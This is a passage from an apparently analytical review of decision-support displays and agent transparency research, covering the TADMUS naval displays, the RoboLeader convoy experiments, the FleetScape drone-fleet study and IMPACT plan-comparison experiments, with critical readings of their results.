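The designers built displays for both kinds of reasoning, recognition and explanation, because they thought officers would make fewer mistakes with tools that matched the way they already think. But a display that speeds up recognition could also speed up mistakes, since an officer who expects an attack may recognise one in a few early signs. The displays for explanation showed officers contrary evidence, partly to prevent this.

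In 1993, Hutchins and Kowalski expected the system to hide all tracks except possible contacts of interest. By 1996 the designers had decided against this filtering, because officers who tried early versions wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire. Morrison and colleagues write that the system should leave as much of the decision as possible with the officers. The system was an agent only in a modest sense, since it assessed tracks and suggested actions but took none itself.

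### One ambiguous aircraft on six displays

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, a companion paper by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison from the same year, describes the six modules of the first prototype, which shared one screen. An invented case can illustrate them. An aircraft, labelled track 7022, takes off from a coastal airfield and appears 45 nautical miles from the ship at 8,000 feet. Two minutes later it is 30 miles away at 12,000 feet. It is flying straight towards the ship at 450 knots and has not answered a radio warning. That morning, intelligence reported that Mirage fighters might attack.

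When the officer selects track 7022, the track summary shows its bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, labelled and aligned. The officer does not have to remember these figures or risk giving one aircraft's altitude to another. The second prototype, DSS-2, added an arrow to show whether altitude was rising, steady or falling, which the Vincennes crew had got wrong.

The track summary also contains the system's assessment, which for 7022 might be "threat". Seeing that word first could influence how the officer reads everything else. Officers who tried the first prototype could disregard its threat assessments and priorities but apparently could not correct them, and they asked for a way to override them.

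**Track history.** This module plots the aircraft's path so far as a line on a graph of altitude against distance from the ship. The line for 7022 slopes upwards as the aircraft comes closer. If someone reports a descent, the officer can see the contradiction without recalling any figures. The graph also outlines the area from which the aircraft could release a weapon and the area that the ship's weapons cover. In the trials, one commanding officer heard the tactical action officer order a warning, looked at this module and immediately understood why.

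The designers drew aircraft 7022's weapon range for the worst case. That is prudent if the aircraft is a Mirage, but it could make an unidentified airliner appear to be in position to fire.

The **response manager** is a row of bars below the graph, on the same distance scale, for planned actions such as checking the airspace, issuing a warning or launching decoys. Each bar runs from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work, and a pointer marks the aircraft's current distance. Suppose the decoy bar runs from 25 miles to 15. At 450 knots, 7022 covers 7.5 miles a minute, so it will enter that range in 40 seconds and leave it 80 seconds later. Colours distinguish completed actions from those still to be done, which addresses the many actions omitted in the baseline study.

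Human-factors researchers distinguish command displays, which tell people what to do, from status displays, which tell them what is happening. The response manager combines the two, with a bar that names an action and a pointer that shows why it should be taken now. The officer still has to give the order. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to avoid a "checklist mentality", but the planned actions suit 7022 only if the officer has understood what kind of aircraft it is.

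**Basis for assessment** shows the officer the evidence for and against a hypothesis, and the assumptions needed to believe it. The evidence that 7022 is a threat is its course, its silence and the intelligence report. The evidence against is that it is climbing, that it is inside a commercial air corridor and that the ship has detected no fighter radar. To accept that it is a threat, the officer must assume that the aircraft carries a weapon, that its pilot heard the warning and that its radar is switched off. If the officer selects "non-threat", the evidence for and against is swapped, and the officer must instead assume that the pilot is not listening on that frequency and that the route passes over the ship by chance.

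An officer can test some of these assumptions, for example by sending a nearby friendly aircraft to check whether 7022 is carrying a weapon. The module also shows which data are missing, which people easily overlook. Hutchins and colleagues cite an earlier study of Army intelligence analysts in which displays that made uncertainties explicit reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another study found the same bias among naval personnel experienced in air defence.

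A weakness of the underlying model is its assumption that the set of possible conclusions is fixed and that each piece of data points to one of them. A course towards the ship fits an attacker and an airliner almost equally well, and the correct conclusion may be one the designers did not list. The module also accepts the sensor data as correct, so it would list a mistaken identification as evidence.

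**Comparison to normal values.** A grid of coloured squares shows whether each of eight parameters fits the typical values for a threat or a non-threat. This supports recognition because the officer doesn't have to recall what is typical. The officer can move the cursor over a square to get details without asking the electronic warfare operator. In Hutchins and colleagues' example, the square for radar signals identifies a type used on the Mirage F-1, which may carry the Exocet missile. For 7022, that square would be marked unknown. The squares for other parameters could seem more precise than they are, because each reduces a gradual scale to fit or misfit. The designers dropped the module from DSS-2 because officers did not like it much or use it as intended.

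**Track priority list and alerts.** This list, at the bottom of the screen, ranks tracks by urgency and gives the next action and latest alert for each. It is meant to keep an officer who is studying 7022 from forgetting the other aircraft, one of which may turn towards the ship. An officer who doubts the ranking can open the basis for assessment to see the reasons. The first prototype listed ten tracks. DSS-2 had room for 18 and showed them as a row of buttons that changed places as priorities changed, so that the movement would catch the eye. The ranking still directs the officer's attention, even though the main map also shows the lower-ranked tracks.

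### What the 1996 evaluation found

Morrison and colleagues tested the first prototype with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team played two peacekeeping scenarios with only their existing displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in total. The scenarios had a great many tracks, little time and several aircraft whose intentions were unclear. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays so that practice would not favour either condition.

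At set times, an observer asked the officers which tracks mattered most. The researchers compared the answers with the choices of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether the teams had taken the actions that the rules of engagement required.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified | Significantly more early and midway through the scenario; no clear difference late |
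| Defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more taken in time |
| Warnings, and illumination with fire-control radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of communications about critical tracks | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

The early improvement is useful because the officers still had several ways to respond at that point. By the end of a scenario, the critical tracks may have been obvious on any display.

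The result for warnings and illumination is harder to interpret. The researchers predicted that officers with a better picture of the situation would take these provocative actions later, but they found no difference. Some of the experts then argued that warnings were a poor measure, since a commander who understood the situation might reasonably hold back. They may be right, but the data would look the same if the prototype had no effect on these decisions.

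Two claims in the paper's abstract go further than its results. The abstract reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but the results section reports no overall difference in clarification, only a change in what the officers asked about. They asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and radar signals, for example, but as many as before about the location of tracks, because the prototype was not linked to the main map. The abstract also suggests that the prototype contributed to lower workload, but the paper gives no workload scores.

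The officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and were looking at it in 66% of the observers' one-minute samples. They mostly used the upper half, which showed the track summary, track history and response manager. They found the basis for assessment helpful when data conflicted and they had time to read it, so it is uncertain how much the Vincennes crew could have used it.

The clearest gain was in defending the ship, which the Stark failed to do. There is much weaker evidence that the displays help prevent the opposite mistake, which the Vincennes made. Officers rated the basis for assessment highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues don't report how many such attacks occurred. They also don't report what officers did when the system's own assessment was wrong, so the study doesn't measure automation bias. The researchers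 lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so they could not identify which ones were responsible for the gains.

### Later tests with DSS-2 and team training

The officers' suggestions shaped DSS-2. It joined the displays to a map and marked the 12-mile limit of territorial airspace. Officers in the baseline study had wrongly warned aircraft inside that limit. DSS-2 also showed the age of each alert in minutes, so officers no longer had to work it out from the clock.

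Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, asked 12 naval officers to use DSS-2 without any training. All had served as watch officers in a combat information centre. The system met his goal for user satisfaction but missed his goals for task completion and ease of use. Six of the 12 failed to identify which tracks were potential threats, and three could not tell from the map whether a particular track was close enough to fire its weapon. Most officers at first mistook the track history graph (by then called the track profile) for a list of their own ship's weapons.

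These were first encounters with the screen, and the officers in the 1996 evaluation had received training and two practice scenarios. Still, a display that needs explaining is a risk for an officer who has not used it for months. Schmorrow asked about six components of DSS-2, but not about the basis for assessment.

The last TADMUS experiment combined the displays with training. It involved 96 officers in 16 teams of six, as Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) describe in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork, and each team's two senior officers used the decision displays. The other eight teams had neither. Johnston and colleagues report that another analysis of the experiment found that the combination improved decision-making.

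This comparison cannot separate the effects of the displays from those of the training, which was substantial. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith's 1999 plan for the experiment, scheduled two and a half hours of computer-based instruction in decision skills, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half hours of practice scenarios with debriefings. The researchers also could not assign participants to the two groups at random, although they tried to balance the officers' specialities. Five further teams had used the displays without the training in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure.

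### Workload, stress and use at sea

Despite the programme's name, the display studies did not vary stress separately from workload. Hutchins and Kowalski state that they manipulated workload and ambiguity. The 1996 scenarios all put officers under time pressure, and the published results include no bodily measures of stress. The displays helped busy officers in a simulator, but the evaluation cannot show whether the benefit would grow or shrink as stress increases.

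Green's training experiment compared low-stress and high-stress scenarios. Training changed performance significantly, but the results on stress level were inconclusive. The scenarios may not have differed enough, and the site he describes had only six teams. In his research questions, Green also treats heavy workload on a team member as the sign of high stress. Johnston and colleagues similarly plan to detect differences in perceived stress with the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire.

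When Schmorrow wrote in September 1998, the system was still a prototype, and the Navy planned to test it formally aboard a ship in 1999. The following year, Johnston and colleagues listed the display components among the TADMUS products that were moving to the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a new console intended to let smaller teams run a combat information centre. The console was also a research project, so the transfer does not show that the displays entered service at sea.

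## RoboLeader: one agent supervising several robots

The naval officers in the decision-display trials judged aircraft that other people were flying, but an operator who directs robots also has to keep them moving. Any robot may stop at an obstacle or need a new route while the operator is watching for threats and answering messages. Early studies of one person managing several robots found higher workload and poorer situation awareness.

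Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory therefore put an agent, called RoboLeader, between the operator and the robots. The operator gives RoboLeader a goal, and RoboLeader collects information from the robots, plans their routes and sends them commands. The operator deals with one agent instead of each robot, and the robots need only simple abilities, such as following a path and avoiding collisions.

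*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews the earlier experiments with RoboLeader, which reduced workload but had mixed effects on performance. In one study, operators finished missions sooner but did not find more targets. In another, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve performance, which sometimes fell at the highest level of autonomy.

Operators also tended to accept whatever RoboLeader recommended. They may have stopped paying attention, or they may have realised that they knew too little to overrule it, which would be a reasonable response to a poor display. In two relevant experiments, Wright and colleagues varied how much of its reasoning RoboLeader displayed and how much the operator could see on the map.

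### How many robots one person can serve

The usual estimate of how many robots one person can serve is neglect time (NT) divided by interaction time (IT), plus one. The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first runs by itself. With an NT of 60 seconds and an IT of 15 seconds, as in the earlier example, the estimate is five robots, and attending to all five takes the whole 75-second cycle.

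An operator with five robots thus has no free time, and no robot has to wait, but only because the robots need attention at even intervals. If all five enter the same fog and stop together, the operator attends to the first at once, but the fifth waits a minute, and the robots' waiting times add up to 150 seconds.

Queues also form without a common cause. Suppose that, on average, each robot still runs for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention, but both times vary at random. In a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet an average of one of the five robots is waiting. This happens because the operator can't use idle time to help robots that don't need attention yet. An average of about 3.2 robots are running, compared with four in strict rotation.

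In combat, demands on the operator are likely to arrive together because they have the same cause. An ambush may stop several vehicles, set off a burst of messages and put new threats on the cameras within a few seconds. RoboLeader can turn the vehicles' separate requests into one proposed route. This leaves the operator with fewer requests to handle, but they still have to check the proposal while dealing with the messages and threats.

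### The convoy task

In both of Wright and colleagues' experiments, participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy, like the one Barnes and colleagues describe, in a simulated city. A map showed the planned route, with icons for possible hazards such as a bomb, a sniper or dense fog. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, RoboLeader suggested another route.

The participant had 15 seconds to acknowledge the suggestion with a click. If they did nothing, the convoy stayed on its original route, so this was a consent system. In the first experiment, everyone acknowledged in time. After the click, the simulation paused until the participant accepted or rejected the route, so the decision itself had no deadline. This makes the task much easier than a real one.

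Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader made six suggestions per mission, two of them wrong. To recognise the wrong ones, participants had to follow text messages from a commander, who confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. If the map still showed a possible bomb but the commander had said the road was safe, the convoy should stay on that road. Participants also had to ignore messages meant for other units.

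The commander also asked 18 questions per mission, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. Throughout, participants watched the vehicles' camera feeds and clicked on hostile figures, whom they had to tell apart from civilians and friendly soldiers.

Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed each experiment. Wright and colleagues recruited them through the University of Central Florida, trained them for about an hour and a half, and required them to pass a test on the icons and tasks. The researchers measured workload but not stress. The task was probably not very stressful, since three other people fell asleep during the first experiment and two during the second.

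They randomly divided each set of participants into three groups of 20, which saw different messages from RoboLeader:

| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | A notice recommending a change of route | The same |
| Reasons | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" | "Recommend revise convoy route: Potential IED (H), Potential Sniper (M), Dense Fog (L)" |
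| Reasons and times | The same, followed by "TOR: 1" | The same, with a time after each hazard, such as "Dense Fog (L), TOR: 4" |

An IED is an improvised explosive device, and TOR (time of report) is the number of hours since RoboLeader received the information. The letters in the second experiment showed whether each hazard had high, medium or low weight in the recommendation. All three groups saw the icons and the commander's messages, so everyone could work out the right answer without RoboLeader's reasons.

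### Reasons with and without a time

The table gives the averages for each group. Each participant received six wrong and twelve right suggestions over the three missions.

| | First: no reasons | First: reasons | First: reasons and times | Second: no reasons | Second: reasons | Second: reasons and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
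| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Targets detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| False alarms | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

In the first experiment, participants who saw no reasons for the agent's suggestions accepted just over half of the wrong ones. Those who saw reasons accepted about a fifth. They also rejected slightly more good suggestions, but the increase was not statistically significant. The reasons therefore helped participants tell good suggestions from bad, which is more useful than making them distrust all suggestions.

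Reasons most likely help because they give the operator something to check. "Potential IED" names the hazard behind the recommendation, so a participant who has just read that the road is clear can see that the recommendation is based on old information. Without the reason, they have to find the icon, remember what it means and connect it with the commander's message themselves. Wright and colleagues think that reasons also made participants more confident about overruling RoboLeader.

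Giving participants the reasons barely changed their decision times, and neither the overall NASA-TLX scores nor the eye-tracking measures showed a significant difference in workload. Participants who were given reasons found as many targets as those who weren't, and raised fewer false alarms.

Participants made a route decision about once every five minutes and spent about eight seconds on it, so by decision time alone, one person could supervise more than 35 such convoys. But this way of estimating robots per operator leaves out the time spent reading the commander's messages, which operators needed to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

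Participants who also saw how old the report was accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions, so most of the gain disappeared. The researchers had hoped that the time would make people think about the quality of the information. They explained what the time meant but not how to use it, which is difficult. A one-hour-old report may seem reliable because it is recent, but the commander's message may be newer. A four-hour-old report of a bomb may be out of date, or the bomb may still be there.

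Wright and colleagues believe that this ambiguity led participants to defer to RoboLeader. They also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed participants, which is harder to believe because that information was a single number. The group given times reported less time pressure than the group given only reasons (46 against 62 on that NASA-TLX scale) and less frustration, although neither difference met the strict threshold the researchers set for comparing six scales. The group given times also did better on questions about what the convoy had passed. The researchers suspect that these participants neglected the route decisions in favour of looking around.

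Perhaps a time simply makes a report look well founded, so people feel they can turn their attention to something else. To test this, researchers would need another group that saw the times and had a clear rule for using them, such as "trust the newer report".

The group shown reasons alone made the fewest incorrect acceptances but rated RoboLeader's usability lowest, at 41 out of 56, compared with 47 for the group without reasons and 46 for the group with times. It also gave the lowest trust ratings, though only the difference from the group with times was significant. A designer who chose the display users liked best might well have picked one that led to more mistakes.

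The first experiment may overstate how badly people behaved, because the researchers told participants that RoboLeader's alternative was at least as safe as the original route. Accepting a wrong suggestion meant an unnecessary detour but, as far as they knew, no extra danger, so someone who was unsure had a fairly good reason to accept.

### A fuller map made people reject more

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on both RoboLeader's route and the original one, so participants had to compare the two. The reasons listed each hazard with its weight. This time, the three groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

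Reasons may have had little room to help, since even participants without them accepted only one in six of the wrong suggestions. Apart from the weights, the messages mostly repeated what the icons already showed. With only 20 people in each group, the researchers could expect to detect a medium-to-large effect but might easily miss a small one, so reasons may still have helped a little.

For participants who were given no reasons for the suggestions, only the map differed between the two experiments. Their incorrect acceptances fell from an average of 3.25 in the first experiment to 1 in the second, which Wright and colleagues call strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. But this group also rejected nearly four of the twelve good suggestions, up from less than one. By these averages, they accepted about 80% of all suggestions in the first experiment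 and about 51% in the second, although two-thirds of the suggestions were right in both.

The fuller map so made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice. Their total number of correct decisions did not rise, and among participants who were shown the agent's reasons it fell from about 16 out of 18 to about 13. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, also reports that the added information led people to reject more advice, however much reasoning the agent displayed.

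Given this result, at least some operators in the earlier studies may have agreed with RoboLeader so often because they lacked the information to challenge it. When participants could see both routes, they challenged it often, and frequently when it was right. However, the two experiments used different people, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to the two maps, so this comparison is weaker than those within each experiment.

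Adding times may have done some harm in the second experiment too. Incorrect acceptances rose to 1.5, though not significantly. Participants given times as well as reasons also found about seven fewer targets than those given only reasons, a borderline significant difference. Overload is more plausible here, because each message could contain several hazards, each with a weight and a time. But the simulation paused during the decision, so longer deliberation did not directly reduce the time for watching the cameras.

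Reasons again added no measurable workload. Average NASA-TLX scores were 67 without reasons, 63 with them and 61 with times, and these differences were not significant. Participants who saw reasons had slightly smaller pupils, which usually indicates less mental effort.

### Differences between operators

Wright and colleagues also tested whether some people were better suited to the task. They measured spatial ability with two tests. In the first, participants looked at two drawings of cubes and decided whether one could be a rotated version of the other. In the second, they used a map to work out which way an aircraft was flying, then decided whether a car park in the pilot's view lay to the north, south, east or west.

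In the first experiment, people with high cube scores made better route decisions, found more targets and raised fewer false alarms. The effects were modest, with cube scores accounting for about 10% of the variation in route decisions. In the second experiment, cube scores still predicted the number of targets found but not the quality of route decisions. Orientation scores now barely predicted the quality of route decisions.

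Reasons may help most those who already read maps well. In the first experiment, among participants given reasons alone, those with high cube scores made better route decisions than those with low scores. In the other two groups, the scores made little difference. In the second experiment, people with a good sense of orientation were better at explaining why the convoy was on its route, but only if they had seen reasons. The statistical tests did not confirm that the benefit of reasons depends on spatial ability. If it does, showing reasons could raise average performance without helping some of the operators who need help most.

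**Attentional control.** Participants rated how well they could concentrate and switch their attention. These ratings had no significant relation to route decisions in the first experiment. In the second, which put more on the screen, people who rated themselves highly did slightly better, but the result was borderline. People who remembered more in a test that also had them read sentences accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but only in the second experiment.

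One questionnaire on attitudes to automation is meant to identify people who are prone to complacency. In the second experiment, high scorers caught fewer wrong suggestions when RoboLeader displayed its reasons, as expected. But they also rejected more good suggestions and reported less trust in the agent, so the questionnaire did not simply measure a tendency to trust machines too much.

**Gaming experience** is another likely influence, and Chen and Barnes included it in their earlier review. Wright and colleagues asked participants how often they played video games, but they set out to analyse differences in spatial ability, attentional control, working memory and complacency. An employer therefore can't use their findings to decide whether to look for gamers.

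The researchers tested many combinations of abilities and outcomes, so some were bound to look significant by chance. Of the relationships described here, only the one between cube scores and targets found appeared in both experiments. That is too little evidence to justify selecting operators by these tests, but it is a good reason to try a display on people with varied abilities before deciding that it works.

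### FleetScape: a pilot with up to fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent display for one pilot supervising a fleet of drones photographing buildings. Unlike RoboLeader, the system has no single leader. Each drone plans its own path and chooses a nearby unfinished wall where few other drones are working. The drones act on these choices without the pilot's approval, but the pilot can step in, so the arrangement is closer to veto than to consent. A drone that becomes too uncertain of its position stops and waits for help.

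The pilot wears a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real room. The main object is a "sandtable", a miniature three-dimensional model of the area. It shows the drones, their planned paths, the points they have scanned, and the finished and unfinished walls. The pilot can surround it with a flat map, a list of each drone's status, and the camera view from a selected drone.

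Selecting a drone brings up its details and moves the sandtable towards it, while the other drones appear as simple markers. The pilot can then fly the drone by hand or draw a new path for it, and the rest of the fleet continues by itself. In an earlier version, the sandtable turned and followed the selected drone automatically. Pilots could take control faster but lost track of the mission around the drone, so the designers replaced this movement with a gentler zoom.

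Xu and colleagues chose the fleet sizes for their study with a version of the robots-per-operator estimate. They divided the average time between one drone's requests for attention by the average time needed to handle one. If the first figure includes the time spent on the request, it equals NT + IT, and dividing it by IT gives NT/IT + 1 again. From trials with three pilots and the planned rate of faults, they calculated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds, which gave an estimate of 10.6 drones per operator.

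Each drone needs about 9% of the pilot's time, so ten drones take up nearly all of it and fifteen would require about 140%. The researchers therefore tested fleets of five, ten and fifteen. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, flew a seven-minute simulated mission with each fleet size. The simulation paused three times per mission, and the pilots answered questions from memory, such as how many drones had stopped and why. The last pause came when a satellite-navigation (GPS) failure coincided with drones returning to land, the kind of overlap that the estimate leaves out.

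| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload (Bedford scale, 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues put the practical range at five to ten drones and say that pilots kept their situation awareness within it. But in their own scores, awareness of the drones' status had already dropped sharply at ten and hardly changed after that. Only the work done per drone followed the estimate, falling mainly beyond ten.

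The larger fleets still did more work in total. Multiplying the averages gives about 200 of the 532 inspection points for five drones, 380 for ten and 480 for fifteen. But most of the professional pilots considered five realistic for real flights, and one said he would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

The pilots also changed how they worked. With five drones, one pilot redirected them to finish the smaller buildings first. With fifteen, he concentrated on keeping them safe and had little attention left for improving the plan. Another kept running through a mental checklist of buildings, collision warnings and batteries. The pilots could take control of any drone at every fleet size, but their effective authority shrank as the fleet grew because they knew less about which drone needed them to step in.

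Six pilots are too few for firm conclusions, especially since their scores varied widely. They used only FleetScape, so the study can't show whether a sandtable works better than an ordinary screen. The simulation had no radio delays and no real danger. Xu and colleagues accept that 10.6 is an upper limit, because real faults would take longer to fix and occur more often. The drones' main problems, such as lost GPS, came with warnings, so the study doesn't show how well pilots would notice a mistake that the software had missed, which was the main test in the RoboLeader experiments.

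Several pilots wanted to plan more before take-off, and two suggested controlling the drones in groups, for example one group per building. Players of strategy games already command large armies this way. Drones are harder to group because one may have a low battery while another has lost its position. Xu and colleagues also propose ranking the alerts so that a drone with both problems comes first. Group control would reduce the number of separate decisions, much as RoboLeader did for the convoy, but the pilot would again need a way to tell when an order that suits the group is wrong for one drone.

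## IMPACT: comparing an agent's plans side by side

When an operator gives one order to a group of drones, someone still has to work out which drones should go and by what route. In IMPACT, a US Department of Defense research project, an agent does this work. It plans missions for a mixed fleet of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats defending a military base, and the operator decides which plan to use. RoboLeader offered one new route at a time, so the operator could only compare it with the old one. In the main experiments connected with IMPACT, the agent offered two complete plans for the same mission, and the researchers varied how much the display showed about them.

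### From a play to two plans

A mission starts when the operator calls a play. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's research on such displays, gives the example of reconnaissance along a route with a set number of aerial and ground vehicles. The agent then chooses the vehicles and their routes. In the version of IMPACT for trained military personnel, the operator can also change the agent's planning constraints or ask for the reasons behind a plan.

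An invented case shows why both controls are useful. Someone reports an unknown boat near the base's harbour, and the operator calls a play for inspecting a vessel. The agent returns Plan A, which sends a fast drone, and Plan B, which sends a slower drone and a patrol boat. It scores each plan from 0 to 10 on three factors, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. But a guard has already reached the boat, and a few minutes earlier the commander ordered a thorough search of the harbour mouth for a second boat.

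| | Score of Plan A | Score of Plan B | Agent's weight | Weight under the new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 9 | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| Fuel | 5 | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Sensor coverage | 6 | 9 | 30% | 70% |

Plan A scores 7.7 to Plan B's 6.5 with the agent's weights, but under the new order Plan B scores 8.1 and Plan A 6.5. If the order has not reached the agent, it will recommend the wrong plan although its arithmetic is correct. The operator cannot tell this from a display that shows only the vehicles and routes. If the display also shows that time counts for 60% of the score, an operator who has read the order can see that the agent is using the old priorities. They can then take Plan B or correct the weights and ask for a new plan.

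*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes displays used in two experiments to compare an agent's plans. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested one in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. It had a text box and a round chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The size and colour of each wedge showed how that factor affected the recommendation. A later version replaced the chart with a panel of text and sliding bars below the map. The panel showed how well each plan was likely to do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and how much weight the agent gave to each factor.

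Other designs put the comparison on the map itself. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a proposal to draw the vehicle that can arrive soonest as the largest icon and to fade any vehicle that lacks the right equipment. The operator could then see at a glance why the agent had passed over the nearest vehicle. The proposal also shows fuel as a grid of blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. Blocks below the line turn red if a plan would use them.

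### Three levels of transparency

Chen's report also introduced the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which most of the research in this area uses. It sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, such as sending the fast drone to the harbour mouth.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as the weight on time or a no-fly zone.
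- Level 3 covers what it predicts, such as the arrival time and the chance of success, and how uncertain those predictions are.

The levels of transparency correspond to perception, comprehension and projection in Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. But they are separate kinds of information that a designer can combine as needed, whereas each of Endsley's levels builds on the one below it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough in an emergency. Some later experiments also treat uncertainty separately, because a display can give a predicted arrival time with or without a margin of error.

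This information is meant to help the operator accept the agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Chen's report warns that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If a display shows that an agent is unreliable, its operator should trust it less. Many of the later studies nevertheless list higher trust among the benefits of transparency. Higher trust is welcome if people had been rejecting good plans, but it could equally mean they have become less careful.

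The 2018 review extends the model to include information the operator gives the agent, such as news that a reported obstacle is gone. It suggests a chat box for such corrections, which would require either extensive operator training or an agent that reads ordinary language well. Today's language models make the second option much easier, but a busy operator would still have to find time to type.

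### Two experiments on choosing a plan

Mercado's team tested the three levels on college students in a simplified base-defence task. Each student supervised two unmanned aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before each mission, the student monitored the vehicles' positions and status and received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant. The commander then gave an order, and the agent offered Plan A as its first choice and Plan B as a fallback.

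In three of every eight missions, Plan B was the better choice because the agent lacked some piece of intelligence, such as a change in the commander's intentions. This was much like the harbour example. The students therefore had a fair chance to catch the mistake by comparing the plan with the messages. However, they had to choose one of the two plans, so the experiment did not test how well people edit an agent's plan.

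Every student used three versions of the display. The fullest version added both predictions and uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up experiment, also with students. They presented early results in 2016 and published a journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, in 2020. In the table, "correct use" means accepting Plan A when it was right.

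| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Basic plan; with reasons; with reasons, predictions and uncertainty | Plan with reasons; with predictions; with predictions and uncertainty |
| Correct use | About 76%, 87% and 89% | Higher with the fullest display than with reasons alone |
| Correct rejection | Higher with reasons than without; highest with the fullest display | Higher with the fullest display than with reasons alone |
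| Trust in the agent's decisions | Rose with more information | Highest with predictions but no uncertainty |
| Trust in its analysis | No significant difference | Highest with the fullest display |
| Response time | No significant difference | Longest with the fullest display |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |

To judge these results, it helps to know how well a student could do without thinking at all. Plan A was right in five missions out of eight, so a student who always accepted it would choose correctly 62.5% of the time, or about 63%. That student would also score 100% for correct use and 0% for correct rejection. A high rate of correct use is therefore no evidence of good judgment by itself. If *U* is the rate of correct use and *R* the rate of correct rejection, the overall score is

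5/8 × *U* + 3/8 × *R*.

With the basic display, *U* was about 76%, which contributes 47.5 percentage points. A student with that rate had to reject 40% of the wrong plans to match someone who accepted every plan. With the fullest display and a *U* of 89%, rejecting 18% of the wrong plans was enough. Below these levels, the team would do better without the operator's checking.

The best evidence for the IMPACT displays is that correct use and correct rejection both improved in each experiment. If the students had only become more willing to accept plans, correct use would have risen and correct rejection would have fallen, so they must have become better at telling good plans from bad ones.

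The evidence is stronger for showing reasons than for showing uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, reasons raised correct use by 11 percentage points, while predictions and uncertainty together added only two more, a difference Bhaskara reports was not significant. In the follow-up by Stowers's team, the display with uncertainty clearly beat the one with reasons alone, but it also contained predictions, so the improvement could have come from either or both. Bhaskara also criticizes the team's 2016 paper for not giving full statistics for correct use. The 2018 review presents the IMPACT research as showing the benefits of informing operators about an agent's uncertainty, which is a stronger conclusion than these comparisons support.

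Published accounts also disagree about response time. The 2018 review reports that students in the follow-up took significantly longer with more transparent displays, and suggests that they needed the extra time to read them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which describes a later experiment, lists the 2020 article among those that found no increase in decision time. If the delay is real, it could matter a great deal during an attack on a base but hardly at all during routine reconnaissance.

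*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of the revised interface, reports that students performed best when the display showed uncertainty, but appeared to find it less usable. Similarly, the convoy operators who saw RoboLeader's reasons made the fewest mistakes and gave it the lowest usability ratings. Mercado's students, however, rated the fullest display the most usable, so people do not always dislike a display that makes them think harder. The displays' wording may partly explain the different ratings. Mercado's display stated, for example, that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain. The later one added what the agent had assumed in order to plan anyway, such as that a search would end quickly. Operators can check such assumptions against other reports, but they also have more to read and judge.

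### A robot that carries supplies

Information about uncertainty was less helpful in experiments on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that travels with a squad of foot soldiers and carries their supplies. The robot chooses its own actions, such as going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and a soldier monitors it on a small display.

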